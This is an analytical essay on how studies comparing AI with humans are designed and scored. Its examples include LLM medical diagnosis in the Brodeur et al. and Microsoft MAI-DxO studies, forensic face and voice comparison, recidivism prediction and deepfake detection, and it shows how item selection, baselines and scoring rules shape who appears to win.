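In the April study, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, reported six experiments. The most realistic used the records of 76 randomly selected patients from the emergency room of a large Boston teaching hospital. OpenAI's o1 model and two experienced doctors read the information available at three moments: triage (the first check of how urgent a case is), the emergency doctor's examination, and admission to a ward or intensive care. Each time, they listed up to five possible diagnoses. Two other doctors graded the lists without knowing which came from a person. A list counted as correct if it contained the exact diagnosis or one very close to it. The patient counts below follow from the published percentages:

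| Stage | o1 | First doctor | Second doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 51 of 76 (67%) | 42 (55%) | 38 (50%) |
| Emergency doctor's examination | 55 (72%) | 47 (62%) | 40 (53%) |
| Admission | 62 (82%) | 60 (79%) | 53 (70%) |

At triage, o1 correctly diagnosed nine more patients than the better of the two doctors, but at admission only two more. Brodeur and colleagues found statistically significant differences at the first two stages. The two doctors differed from each other by four to seven patients, so a third doctor might well have matched o1 at admission. The model's lead at triage was larger than any gap between the two doctors.

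The team used the patients' real records, not tidied summaries, and the blinding worked. When asked whether a person or an AI had written each list, one grader answered "can't tell" for 84% of the lists and the other for 94%. The two graders gave the same score only 54% of the time, but because they didn't know whose list they were grading, their disagreements would tend to make a real gap harder to see, not create one. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, Aldo Faisal of Imperial College London called the evaluation "exemplary".

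The sample also changed slightly before publication. The preprint, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024), reported on 79 patients and called the AI's abilities superhuman. The *Science* version reports on 76 and no longer uses that word. o1's margin over the better doctor at triage only moved from 11.4 to 11.8 points, so dropping the three patients did not create its lead.

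### Internists in place of emergency doctors

NPR's headline first said that AI had outperformed emergency doctors. NPR corrected it the next day because the two doctors worked in internal medicine. Local station WRVO's copy of the story, *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026), has a note explaining the correction, but its photo caption still refers to "ER doctors".

Internists mostly treat patients after admission, where o1's lead over them was smallest. Its lead was largest at triage, the stage furthest from their usual work. This may be because emergency doctors are better than internists at guessing a diagnosis from a few lines of notes, or because everyone's answers converge as test results come in. Nobody has given the same 76 records to emergency doctors, so the lead at triage might shrink or disappear against them.

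Brodeur and colleagues tested diagnosis, but they acknowledge that decisions in an emergency room are often about who needs care first, where to send each patient and what to do immediately. They call their experiment a proof of concept. The doctors and the AI gave second opinions from text, and no patient's care depended on them. Gustavo Carneiro of the University of Surrey praised the paper but told the Science Media Centre that its press release was too optimistic in saying the AI had outperformed doctors in "emergency room decisions".

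News reports can also understate an AI's lead. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) compared o1's 67% with 55% for physicians, but 55% was the better of two doctors' scores, and their average was 53%.

Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield pointed out that the patients came from one elite hospital and that the paper doesn't analyze where the AI fails, such as whether its errors are concentrated among older people or those with unusual symptoms. The sample also left out people whom the emergency doctors examined and sent home, because every record ran through to admission. Using a single hospital and only admitted patients doesn't affect who did better on these 76 patients, but either limit could change the result elsewhere. Adam Rodman, one of the study's senior authors, told NPR that the AI would probably have done less well with the records of someone who had spent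 a month in the hospital.

### How long lists earn marks

Doctors often list several possible diagnoses, called a differential diagnosis, before settling on one. A researcher who scores such a list has to decide how much credit to give for a correct diagnosis in seventh place. If a correct diagnosis counts at any position, longer lists have an advantage.

Suppose an AI and a doctor are equally good at diagnosis. For each, the first diagnosis listed is right 40% of the time, the first three include the right one 65% of the time, and the first ten include it 85% of the time. If the doctor lists three diagnoses, the AI lists ten, and a correct answer anywhere on the list counts, the AI scores 85% and the doctor scores 65%. If only the first diagnosis counts, both score 40%.

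The same AI answers can get very different scores depending on what counts as correct. Brodeur and colleagues gave o1-preview, an early version of o1, 143 difficult cases published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Its first diagnosis was right in 52% of them, and its list of possible diagnoses included the right one in 78%. Also accepting diagnoses that were very close or potentially helpful raised the figure to 98%.

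Generous scoring alone doesn't explain the AI's advantage, though. An earlier study had collected doctors' answers for 101 of these cases, and o1-preview did better than those doctors on both the first diagnosis and the first ten. In the emergency experiment, the limit of five diagnoses reduced the advantage of a long list but may not have removed it, since a doctor who wrote three would have had fewer chances to be right than an AI that wrote five. The simplest safeguard is to report the score for the first diagnosis alongside the score for the list.

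A rule that only checks whether the right diagnosis is on the list also has no penalty for wrong ones, even though each extra disease listed may lead to another blood test or scan.

Microsoft's study used a stricter rule. The AI or the doctor had to commit to one final diagnosis, and adding an unrelated disease to a correct answer lowered the grade to 3 out of 5, which counted as wrong. This rule removes the reward for listing everything, but gives no credit to a doctor who sensibly keeps two possibilities open.

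Listing possible diagnoses may be a weak point for AI. According to HealthDay's *large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026), a study published two weeks before the Boston one found that language models were accurate on final diagnoses but did worse at listing the possibilities. The two studies are consistent, because a model's lists can be poor by an absolute standard and still be better than doctors'.

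### Doctors' scores from earlier studies

Brodeur and colleagues describe a baseline of hundreds of physicians, but the physicians were spread unevenly across the experiments. One experiment, on estimating the probability of a disease before and after a test, used 553 doctors and other practitioners but only five cases. The experiment with real emergency patients used two doctors, so readers may greatly overestimate its size if they assume the baseline of hundreds applies to it.

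In several experiments the team tested only the new model and took the doctors' scores from earlier papers. Two of these comparisons give median scores for four groups:

| Cases | o1-preview | GPT-4 | Doctors with GPT-4 | Doctors with conventional resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five on managing a patient | 89% | 42% | 41% | 34% |
| Six on diagnosis | 97% | 92% | 76% | 74% |

Reusing old scores saves doctors' time, but it means that graders didn't score the AI's and the doctors' answers together without knowing whose were whose. If the new graders were more lenient than the old ones, o1-preview would have an advantage over everyone else in the table, including GPT-4, whose scores are also old. That might explain a few points of the increase from 42% to 89%. It is much less likely to explain all of o1-preview's lead over the doctors on those cases, which the team estimated at 48 points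 (confidence interval 38 to 59). Regrading the old answers blind, mixed in with the new ones, would show how much any difference in leniency mattered.

o1-preview's lead on the six diagnostic cases is less secure. It was an estimated 20 points, but the interval ran from just below zero to 41, so even a small difference in grading could matter. o1-preview was also not significantly better than doctors at including the dangerous diagnoses that no doctor should miss. The abstract's claim that the AI outperformed the doctors in all experiments is therefore slightly too strong.

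o1-preview also had a large lead on a scale that measures how well someone writes up their reasoning. On 20 teaching cases, each in four stages, it got a perfect score on 78 of 80 write-ups, compared with 28 of 80 for senior doctors. Clear notes are useful, but a language model could score higher on this scale because it writes fluently and without tiring, even if it is no better at finding the disease.

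### Several gaps from Microsoft's benchmark

Microsoft's tool, MAI-DxO, starts with two or three sentences about a patient and has to request everything else. The *Science* study tested it on journal cases and on emergency admissions. 박 reported these scores, from which the last two columns follow:

| Cases and conditions | MAI-DxO | Doctors | Lead in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Journal cases, doctors without references | 83% | 22% | 61 | 3.7 |
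| Journal cases, doctors with textbooks and internet search | 83% | 36% | 47 | 2.3 |
| US emergency admissions | 80% | 47% | 33 | 1.7 |

The AI leads the doctors by a wide margin in all three rows, but the first lead is nearly twice the third. The AI's score hardly changes between the rows, while the doctors' score more than doubles. Doctors find cases from ordinary hospital records easier than the journal's cases. The easier cases may have raised the doctors' score by about 11 points if those who judged the emergency cases had references, or by about 25 if they had none.

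Journalists used different rows of the table. The ratio in Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026) fits the second row. The subheading of 박's article gave a ratio of 3.7 for both rare diseases and emergencies, although the ratio for emergencies was 1.7. The full headline of IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* (2026) compares the AI with "Real Doctors", while the summary specifies generalists.

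A ratio is also an odd way to compare accuracy because it depends mostly on how badly the doctors do, so the hardest cases produce the largest ratios. If doctors score above 27%, nothing can be 3.7 times as accurate, since that would require a score above 100%.

### Objections that only shrink the lead

Critics of the 2025 preprint objected most to the ban on reference materials. Nori and colleagues imposed it to keep doctors from looking up the published answers and to measure what they could do themselves. They also noted that search engines now show AI-written summaries. The 2026 figures suggest that the ban accounted for about 14 points of the gap between the AI and the doctors, leaving 47 points.

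The preprint's doctors may also have hurried, since the team asked them to complete as many cases as possible, though it set no time limit. More time would probably have helped, but even the best doctor did worse than GPT-4o, which scored 49% on the full set of cases and is a much weaker model than the one behind MAI-DxO.

The doctors in the preprint diagnosed fewer cases than the AI did, but if anything, this slightly favored the doctors. On the 56 cases that both diagnosed, a version of MAI-DxO scored 84% and the doctors scored 20%. That lead of 64 percentage points is slightly larger than the 60 implied by the preprint's abstract.

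MAI-DxO's simulated panel of five doctors added little accuracy, so it also gave the AI little unfair advantage over one real doctor. The underlying model, o3, scored 79% without the panel. The doctors had to make their requests one at a time, while the AI could make several at once, but MAI-DxO's accuracy on the 56 cases didn't change when the team limited it to one request at a time.

Another language model, called the gatekeeper, held each patient's file and answered requests for information. If someone ordered a test that the real patient never had, the gatekeeper made up a plausible result that fitted the case. In one example from the preprint, MAI-DxO ordered a biopsy, leg X-rays and a genetic test to check for a rare disease. The gatekeeper made up a biopsy result and X-ray findings that closely matched those MAI-DxO had listed as confirming the disease. Real biopsies can be inconclusive,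 so made-up results may inflate everyone's scores, especially those of whoever orders the most specific tests. Doctors who checked 508 of the gatekeeper's responses flagged only eight as potentially problematic and concluded that none gave away the diagnosis. Both sides used the same gatekeeper, so the made-up results probably explain only a small part of the large gap between their scores.

### What could reverse the result

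AI might not outperform specialists. According to 박, TechCrunch pointed out that specialists or teams handle such cases in real hospitals. Nori and colleagues acknowledge that no single doctor could be expected to master the full range of the journal's cases, and they ask whether AI should instead be compared with a whole hospital team of generalists and specialists.

The journal cases can't fairly test whether AI outperforms a hospital team. The reference standard is the published diagnosis, which in most cases presumably came from the hospital that treated the patient. That hospital's team would score close to 100% on its own cases, because a case without a diagnosis would be unlikely to appear in the series. A fair comparison would need new patients and reference diagnoses that neither the AI nor the teams had helped to set. Until then, the evidence supports only the claim that AI does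 better than a generalist working alone.

A more serious gap is that the cases include no healthy patients. Suppose 1,000 people see a family doctor about vague symptoms, and 10 of them have a serious rare disease. The AI finds 8 of the 10 and the doctor finds 4, roughly in line with their scores on the journal cases. If the AI wrongly names a serious disease in 5% of the other 990 people and the doctor does so in 1%, the AI would raise about 50 false alarms and the doctor about 10. The doctor would then be right for about 98% of the 1,000 people, and the AI for about 95%.

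The false-alarm rates in this example are invented. The AI's real rate could be as low as a doctor's or lower, in which case the AI would easily outperform the doctor. A test can't measure that rate if every patient in it has a disease notable enough to publish. The emergency admissions are closer to ordinary practice, but those patients were also all ill enough to be admitted.

Nori and colleagues acknowledge these limits and say that their results "do not yet establish the clinical efficacy" of the tool. They also call their measure of doctors' performance a first approximation. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-author who heads Microsoft AI, made a bolder claim in public, calling the work an important step toward medical superintelligence.

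Stronger models have since overtaken both o1 and GPT-5, the default model in the version of *SDBench* that Nori, Daswani and colleagues released for other researchers. The AI lead on hard cases was already large and has probably grown, so objections about details such as the doctors' pace matter even less. But a more capable model doesn't necessarily raise fewer false alarms, and only a test that includes healthy people can measure whether it does.

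### From better diagnoses to better care

In a *JAMA* article, Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla drew the much broader conclusion that AI alone would probably do medicine's cognitive work better than doctors, even those who use AI. The head of the American Medical Association replied that some of their evidence came only from simulations.

That objection applies to Microsoft's study and partly to the Boston one, which used real records but produced opinions nobody acted on. It doesn't overturn the scores, because doctors in a simulation face the same cases as the AI, and the artificial setting alone is unlikely to explain a lead of 33 points or more. The objection is much stronger against a claim about care, because a correct diagnosis helps only if someone examines the patient properly, chooses a treatment the patient accepts and notices when it isn't working.

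Wachter (2026) makes a similar objection in *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited*, but concedes more about what AI can do. He agrees that AI will eventually be able to turn a messy real case into an accurate summary of the problem, which many people had thought only doctors could do. But he thinks Emanuel and his co-authors pay too little attention to what doctors offer beyond diagnosis and choice of treatment, and to the likelihood that patients will keep valuing it. Better diagnostic scores can't settle that disagreement, because it is about what else patients need.

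The claim that AI alone beats doctors who use AI is easier to test, and Brodeur and colleagues provide some evidence from two sets of cases taken from earlier studies. On the diagnostic cases, doctors with GPT-4 scored 76%, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. On the management cases, they scored 41% and GPT-4 alone scored 42%. Xing suggested that the near-tie might mean doctors were deferring to the AI. But doctors who simply copied GPT-4 on the diagnostic cases would have scored about 92%, so they apparently overruled some of its correct answers.

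These results lend some support to Emanuel and his co-authors, but they come from 11 written cases and doctors using an old model. Doctors might learn when to trust a better one. Microsoft's new study with real patients is at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, the hospital that supplied the 76 records for the April study. If the new study includes people who turn out to have nothing serious, it could provide a false-alarm rate, which the journal cases can't.

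## What do the comparisons in forensic work show?

Police and courts ask people to decide whether two photographs show the same person, whether two recordings contain the same voice, and whether a defendant is likely to be arrested again. Researchers have compared software with people on all three questions. The face studies are the most informative about item selection, because overlapping groups of researchers ran them for over a decade and published their rules for choosing the pairs of photographs.

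### Pairs graded by an outdated algorithm

In *Face Recognition Algorithms Surpass Humans* (2007), O'Toole, Phillips and colleagues tested seven algorithms from a US government competition. The algorithms had scored the similarity of about 128 million pairs of photographs. One photograph in each pair had passport-style lighting and the other was taken somewhere like a corridor. Nobody can judge that many pairs, so the team gave people 240 of them, 120 easy and 120 difficult.

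An eighth algorithm, already out of date, was used to sort the pairs by difficulty. A same-person pair counted as difficult if the algorithm's similarity score was more than two standard deviations below the average for same-person pairs, and as easy if it was more than two above. The rule was reversed for pairs showing different people, so the difficult ones were lookalikes. All the faces were white and both faces in a pair were of the same sex, so nobody could answer from race or sex alone.

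The raters were 49 university students, who earned course credit and saw each pair for two seconds. Six of the seven algorithms beat them on the easy pairs, but only three did on the difficult ones.

The two-second limit doesn't seem to have held the students back, since 22 other students with unlimited time did no better. The choice of pairs is a bigger limitation. If the similarity scores followed a bell curve, this rule would take pairs only from the top and bottom 2.3%. The study therefore can't show how many of the algorithms would have beaten the students on the ordinary pairs in between.

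The students also made more mistakes on the difficult pairs, so something that made these pairs hard for the outdated algorithm also made them hard for the students. But three algorithms that had been ahead of the students fell behind on these pairs. Those algorithms may have relied on some of the same image features as the one that chose the pairs, and so shared its errors. That would be a mild case of selecting test items based on one side's mistakes.

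### Pairs that the machines got wrong

O'Toole, An and colleagues (2012), in *Comparing face recognition algorithms to humans on challenging tasks*, graded difficulty with much stronger algorithms. They combined the scores of three of the best algorithms from a later competition to sort face pairs into good, moderate and poor. The same people appeared at every level, so the levels differed in factors such as lighting, hairstyle and expression, but not in how distinctive the faces were. Algorithms were more accurate than people on the good and moderate pairs and about equally accurate on the poor pairs.

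The machines' lead disappeared partly because a pair counted as poor only if strong algorithms had given it a misleading score. O'Toole and her co-authors also suggest that the algorithms may have done so well on the better photographs by using fine details of a particular view, which people tend to ignore because such details are unreliable when conditions change.

Rice, Phillips and colleagues (2013), in *Unaware Person Recognition from the Body when Face Identification Fails*, used algorithms to find photographs in which the face gave no useful clue to identity. People who saw only the faces performed close to chance. People who saw the whole photograph were accurate, even when the face was hidden, with no loss of accuracy. They thought they had relied mainly on the face, but their eye movements showed that they looked more at the body. Because they were mostly not using the faces, it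 would be misleading to claim from these results that people beat machines on the hardest faces.

In *Comparison of Human and Computer Performance Across Face Recognition Experiments*, Phillips and O'Toole (2014) reviewed the comparisons made up to then and concluded that algorithms were consistently better on frontal still photographs, while people were better on video and on difficult still pairs. In the studies above, though, the "difficult" pairs were the ones difficult for algorithms.

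### Twenty pairs and five groups of people

The best-known comparison came after deep learning had transformed face recognition algorithms. In *Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms*, Phillips, Yates and colleagues (2018) tested 184 people and four neural networks on 20 pairs of photographs, 12 showing the same person and eight showing different people.

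The team wanted pairs that would challenge experts, so it screened for difficulty using both algorithms and people. It started with 9,307 photographs of 507 people at an American university. For the first pool, it took pairs on which algorithms from 2006 had been less accurate, then kept those on which the best quarter of students in earlier experiments had made the most errors. The second pool came from pairs that the 2006 algorithms had got entirely wrong. The team then ranked the pairs in both pools by how hard forensic examiners had found them in an earlier test with a 30-second limit, and took 12 from the first pool and eight from the second.

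Forensic facial examiners make slow, detailed comparisons that can support testimony in court. Reviewers make faster comparisons, often to generate leads. Super-recognizers have exceptional natural ability with faces but no training. Fingerprint examiners served as a control group with different forensic training, and students represented the general public.

| People | Median AUC | Closest algorithm |
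|---|---|---|
| 57 facial examiners | 0.93 | Newer 2017 network (0.96) |
| 30 facial reviewers | 0.87 | Older 2017 network (0.85) |
| 13 super-recognizers | 0.83 | Older 2017 network (0.85) |
| 53 fingerprint examiners | 0.76 | 2016 network (0.76) |
| 31 students | 0.68 | 2015 network (0.68) |

The human baseline was unusually good. Everyone except the students had three months to finish, and the examiners and reviewers worked in their own laboratories with their own tools. Phillips and colleagues chose 20 pairs because examiners said they were willing to compare that many in three months. The students did the test in one sitting, which may have widened the gap between them and the experts, but examiners had also outperformed students on the earlier 30-second test.

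The best network scored higher than 73% of the face specialists and lower than 35% of the examiners. Scores varied so much that every specialist group had at least one member below the median student. A professional title was therefore a weak guarantee of accuracy in any one case, and UNSW Sydney, one of the universities involved, noted that a single examiner commonly presents such evidence in court.

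### What 20 hard pairs can show

AUC compares each same-person pair with each different-person pair, so 12 of the first and eight of the second give only 96 comparisons. The best network got 92 right and the median examiner about 89, a lead of about three. Each different-person pair is used in 12 comparisons, so replacing just one could in principle have changed a score by up to 0.125, four times the network's lead. The test therefore can't establish whether the network or the typical examiner is better, even on pairs of this kind.

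It is much stronger evidence that examiners beat students, because that gap was 0.25, both groups were fairly large, and the result agrees with other tests.

The most important figure for a court may be how often an examiner is confidently wrong. Examiners gave the highest "same person" rating to pairs of different people in about four of 456 judgements, or 0.9%, with a confidence interval reaching 2.2%. But the 456 judgements cover only eight pairs, and the interval is about as wide as it would be if every judgement were independent. Eight other pairs of lookalikes could have produced a noticeably different rate.

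These error rates also don't carry over to casework. The team had excluded the easy pairs, which would make the rates too high for a typical case. But the photographs were roughly frontal and came from a good camera, which would make the rates too low for cases where police have only a few blurred frames from a ceiling camera, as they often do. In *Peepers & Pixels*, Merino, Pangelinan and colleagues (2025) shrank one photograph in each pair until the pupils were only 10 pixels apart. Untrained people were then right 50.7% of the time, but their confidence still averaged 77%.

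Merino and colleagues also collected earlier results that show how much the choice of pairs alone can change human accuracy. On one widely used test, where both photographs of a person came from the same session, untrained people were right 90% of the time. On another, where the photographs were taken months apart and the pairs of different people were picked by hand because they looked alike, untrained people were right 66% of the time. An algorithm with 80% accuracy on both tests would be less accurate than untrained people on the first and more accurate on the second.

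### The same network on two tests

An algorithm's rank can change just as much. The 2015 network in the table is public. In *Unlocking the power of partnership*, Phillips, Jeckeln and colleagues (2025) used the same published design on an older test of 84 pairs, half showing the same person.

| Test | 2015 network's AUC | Compared with people |
|---|---|---|
| 20 pairs | 0.68 | Level with the median student |
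| 84 pairs | 0.947 | Above most of 73 people, including 27 examiners |

The people who took the 84-pair test had only 30 seconds per pair, which helps to explain why so many experts scored below the network. But their time limit can't explain why the network itself scored 0.68 on one test and 0.947 on the other, so that difference must come mainly from the pairs. Depending on the test, someone who evaluated only this network could have reported that AI was no better than a student or that it outperformed a group that was over a third forensic examiners.

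### Adding a person to a machine

In the 2018 study, averaging one examiner's ratings with the best network's gave a median AUC of 1, meaning no errors. That was better than averaging two examiners' ratings. Without the network, it took four examiners or three super-recognizers to reach the same median. Averaging ten students' ratings gave only 0.88.

A perfect score means little with only eight lookalikes, but the gain from pairing is real, since Phillips, Jeckeln and colleagues found it again on the 84 pairs. They also found that partners gain more when they are closer in accuracy, and that if one is much worse, the average is worse than the better partner alone. A person helped the machine if their AUC was within about 0.09 of the machine's on the 84 pairs, or within about 0.19 on the 20 pairs.

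The choice of people therefore determines whether "human plus AI" beats the network alone. When the team combined the best network with each of the 184 people from the 2018 study, one at a time, the mean AUC was 0.944, slightly below the network's 0.958 alone. When the team combined it only with people who were close enough to the network, and used the network alone for the rest, the mean rose to 0.975. This second figure is somewhat inflated because the team chose the people and scored the combinations on the same 20 pairs.

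### How good are super-recognizers?

Super-recognizers scored lower than examiners in the 2018 study, although the difference wasn't statistically significant. *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition* reports the opposite order. Seven super-recognizers scored 97% on a matching test in which the photographs also showed the body, compared with 90% for examiners and 82% for students. The seven-point gap between super-recognizers and examiners could also be due to chance.

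Part of the explanation may be how the 2018 study defined a super-recognizer. Ramon and Vowels (2026), in *Demonstrating the Super-Recognizer advantage for law enforcement*, criticize the study for accepting people who had scored above average on any one of several published tests. They applied a stricter rule, based on three laboratory tests, to 270 Berlin police officers, who also took five tests made from real police material. The 68 officers who qualified did better as a group on all five. The rule was less reliable for individuals, because it missed some officers who were good at the police tests.

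The scoring may also have affected the results. According to *Forensic facial examiners versus super-recognizers* (Hahn, Tang and colleagues, 2022), examiners use the whole seven-point scale, while super-recognizers' answers cluster at the confident ends, which can lower the super-recognizers' AUC. Suppose two raters each get 90% of same-person pairs and 90% of different-person pairs right. If one answers only "certainly the same" or "certainly different", that rater's AUC is 0.90. If the other uses the points in between to show doubt, that rater's AUC could be about 0.96 under the bell-curve assumption used earlier. An algorithm gets this benefit automatically because its scores are continuous.

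Nobody yet knows how super-recognizers compare with current face recognition software on real police material. Ramon and Vowels list this among the open questions.

### When software picks the hard cases

Today's algorithms are far better than those of 2018. According to Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers depends on the face recognition*, current systems miss under 1% of same-person pairs when they wrongly match fewer than one in a million different-person pairs. Those figures are for good photographs of the kind governments use. *Super-recognizers sample visual information of superior computational value for facial recognition* describes such systems as at least equal to the best people.

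Edakoth and colleagues tested whether people can catch the errors that such accurate systems still make. They took four commercial algorithms and searched nearly nine million comparisons for pairs of different people that each algorithm would wrongly match. They sorted these pairs by how strict an algorithm's setting would have to be to reject them. Each of 801 untrained volunteers then judged nine such pairs and three pairs showing the same person, without knowing what the algorithm had decided.

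The design happens to give an extreme example of how a threshold decides the winner. All the same-person pairs scored above the strictest setting and all the others below it, so an algorithm's results on its own 12 pairs follow from the selection. The average reviewer's figures below follow from the published error rates:

| Judge | Same-person pairs right (of 3) | Different-person pairs right (of 9) | Accuracy |
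|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm allowing one false match per thousand | 3 | 0 | 25% |
| Algorithm allowing one false match per million | 3 | 9 | 100% |
| Average reviewer | 2.0 | 7.8 | 82% |

Edakoth and colleagues say they weren't trying to compare people with algorithms, and these pairs couldn't support such a comparison. Reviewers accepted 8.5% of the false matches that get through only at loose settings, but 21% of those that get through even at much stricter ones. A stricter setting therefore leaves fewer false matches, but the remaining ones are harder for people to detect. The volunteers were probably cautious partly because three quarters of their pairs showed different people.

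Reviewers' errors also depended on which algorithm had chosen the pairs, even though the four algorithms were about equally accurate. An agency that buys software therefore also chooses the test items its staff will face. *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (2026) describes a similar effect in an experiment by Clothier and colleagues. Examiners picking a person from a list of candidates did worse when a newer, more accurate algorithm had drawn up the list, because its wrong candidates looked more like the target. If examiners' scores fall over the years, it may be because their cases have become harder.

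The size of the database has a similar effect. Merino and colleagues describe the search that led Detroit police to wrongly arrest Robert Williams in 2020. The software compared a poor surveillance image with about 49 million photographs, and two algorithms each returned 243 candidates. An analyst chose an expired license photograph of Williams, which was ninth on one list and absent from the other. Even at one false match per million, a search of that size would return about 49 strangers, all of them close lookalikes.

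By March 2026, at least nine wrongful arrests in the US had been tied to mistaken face recognition, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*. These cases show that laboratory scores for algorithms or people are a poor guide to the accuracy of a process in which software searches millions of faces, a person picks one, and police may skip the checks that would have cleared the suspect. They don't show that the algorithms are worse than people at matching faces, because eyewitnesses and detectives misidentify people too.

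### Voices in the courtroom

For voice comparison, the appropriate human baseline comes from the law. Common-law courts generally admit expert testimony only if it helps the judge or jury decide something they couldn't decide as well by themselves. A judge can listen to both recordings, so a voice-comparison system first has to outperform an ordinary listener, even though a trained phonetician might do better.

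In *Speaker identification in courtroom contexts*, Basu, Bali and colleagues (2022) ran this comparison with recordings that reproduced the conditions of a real case, rather than recordings chosen for difficulty. In that case, one recording was a telephone call with office noise in the background and the other was a police interview in an echoing room. Listeners judged how probable it was that both recordings came from the same speaker. Because judges and jurors differ in their familiarity with a speaker's language and accent, the study included listeners who shared the speakers' accent, listeners who spoke English with a different accent, and listeners who were less familiar with English.

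The system outperformed every listener. This is good evidence for admitting its output in cases with similar recordings, since a court has to ask whether the system does better than listeners would. It is not evidence that the system beats experts, and the result may not hold for a different kind of recording. The scoring also penalized confident mistakes heavily, so listeners could do worse than the system because they were overconfident as well as because they were poor at the task. A jury would be harder to beat than a single listener if jurors' errors partly cancel out, as face examiners' errors do.

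### Predicting who will be arrested again

More realistic conditions don't always help human judges. American courts use a commercial tool called COMPAS to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend. In *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism*, Dressel and Farid (2018) recruited 400 people online and showed them short descriptions of 1,000 Florida defendants, with a few facts such as age, sex and criminal record. Each participant predicted whether 50 of the defendants would reoffend, and learned after every answer whether it was right. Their average accuracy was 62%, and a majority vote of the 20 people who saw each defendant reached 67%. COMPAS was 65% accurate on the same defendants.

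This result does not prove that the tool was no better than a stranger on the internet, though many readers thought it did. Unlike the participants, a judge waits months or years to learn what a defendant did, and often never finds out. Nearly half of these defendants were arrested again within two years, so participants who guessed "yes" about half the time were close to the actual rate.

Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020) changed these conditions in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*. They first repeated the original design and got nearly the same tie. They then removed the feedback, used three other sets of defendants with different rates of rearrest, and in some conditions gave people and algorithms more information about each defendant. The algorithms did better than people on all three sets, and the gap was widest without feedback.

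The largest gap was for violent crime, where only about 11% of defendants were arrested again. COMPAS was right 89% of the time, people with feedback 83%, and people without it 60%. These figures exaggerate the tool's skill, because someone who predicted that no defendant would be arrested for violence would also have been right 89% of the time. Most of the 23-point improvement with feedback probably came from people learning how rare violent rearrest is and adjusting their thresholds for predicting it.

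Algorithms also did better than people when both had more risk factors to use, so the threshold doesn't explain everything. People seem to have trouble weighing many facts at once, while a statistical model can use each additional fact that helps. The original study's short descriptions therefore spared people a task they do badly, although a judge's file is usually long. Neither study tested judges, who have experience and see the defendant in person, and both counted arrests, which leave out crimes that the police never solve.

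## What do the comparisons on deepfakes and generated images show?

A deepfake is an image, video or recording of a person that someone has made or altered with AI. Detection software learns from labelled examples, so it tends to learn the traces that particular generating programs leave. Whether it beats people therefore depends heavily on whether the fakes in the test resemble those examples, and also on whether the researchers kept only the fakes that looked most convincing to people.

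### One study with two winners

AI is better than people at spotting fake photographs of faces, but people are better at spotting fake videos, according to the University of Florida's *Machines spot deepfake pictures better than humans*. *Is this real?* (Pehlivanoglu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the tests behind this announcement. About 2,200 students rated 200 faces, and about 1,900 students rated 70 ten-second videos. Half the items in each set were fake. The team also ran two detectors on each set, and the table shows the better one:

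| Items and judge | Fakes recognized | Real items recognized | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, students | 31% | 67% | 49% |
| Faces, detector | 97% | 97% | 97% |
| Videos, students | 50% | 75% | 63% |
| Videos, detector | 83% | 14% | 49% |

The other detector scored 79% on the faces and 39% on the videos.

The Science News headline *AI models spot deepfake images, but people catch fake videos* is misleading about the videos. The students who judged them caught only half of the fakes, while the detector caught 83%. The detector scored lower overall because it also called 86% of the real videos fake, so it could not tell the two apart. It would still have scored higher than the students if more than about 65% of the videos had been fake.

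The choice of faces favored the software. The team made the fakes with StyleGAN2, a face generator from 2020, and removed those with visible flaws such as warping. This took away clues people could have used but probably left most of the statistical traces detectors look for. The team also chose its two image detectors because earlier research showed they could find the traces this type of generator leaves. We don't know how much removing the flawed fakes lowered the students' score.

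The choice of video detectors had the opposite effect. The videos came from a large collection that Facebook released for a detection competition in 2020. Pehlivanoglu and colleagues left out detectors trained on that collection because the training data might have included the test videos. They acknowledge that this may have kept the software from performing at its best.

So the two tests differed in more than whether the faces moved. The fake photographs were of a kind the detectors were known to be good at spotting, while the fake videos came from a collection they hadn't been trained on. According to the university's announcement, people won on videos because videos contain extra cues, such as movement and timing. Those cues may be why the students did better on videos than on photographs, though the face swaps may also have been cruder fakes. They don't explain why the software's score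 fell from 97% on photographs to 49% on videos.

The students also differed widely in how well they judged the photographs. Their mean AUC was 0.53, barely above guessing, but individual scores ranged from 0.31 to 0.92. If all of them had been guessing, the best would have scored about 0.64 and the worst about 0.36. So at least one student could do the task well, and at least one other could tell the two kinds of face apart but mistook the fakes for the real ones.

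### Familiar and unfamiliar fakes

An earlier experiment used better-prepared software. In *Deepfake Detection by Human Crowds, Machines, and Machine-informed Crowds*, Groh, Epstein and colleagues (2021) tested 15,016 people and the leading detector from the Facebook competition. They found that people and the detector were about equally accurate but made different mistakes. *Diverse Misinformation* (2022) reports scores of 66% for people and 65% for the detector.

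In the Florida study the scores were 63% and 49%. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different videos, and some in the earlier study showed politicians. But people scored nearly the same in both, so most of the change was in the software's score.

The Florida result might have reversed if the team had included GenConViT, a detector it left out because of the data the detector was trained on. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Murtfeldt and colleagues, 2025) reports an AUC of 0.96 for GenConViT on the kinds of test its developers had used. The students' average AUC on the videos was 0.67.

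The effect of familiarity is clearest in a study of fake speech, *Warning*. It compared people with detectors trained on similar fakes and detectors trained on different ones:

| Judge | AUC |
|---|---|
| Detectors trained on similar fakes | 1.00 |
| Average of many listeners' answers | about 0.95 |
| Individual listeners | about 0.75 |
| Detectors trained on different fakes | 0.25 |

At 0.25, the detectors usually rated real clips as more suspicious than fake ones. A researcher could therefore make the same listeners look much worse than a perfect detector or much better than a useless one.

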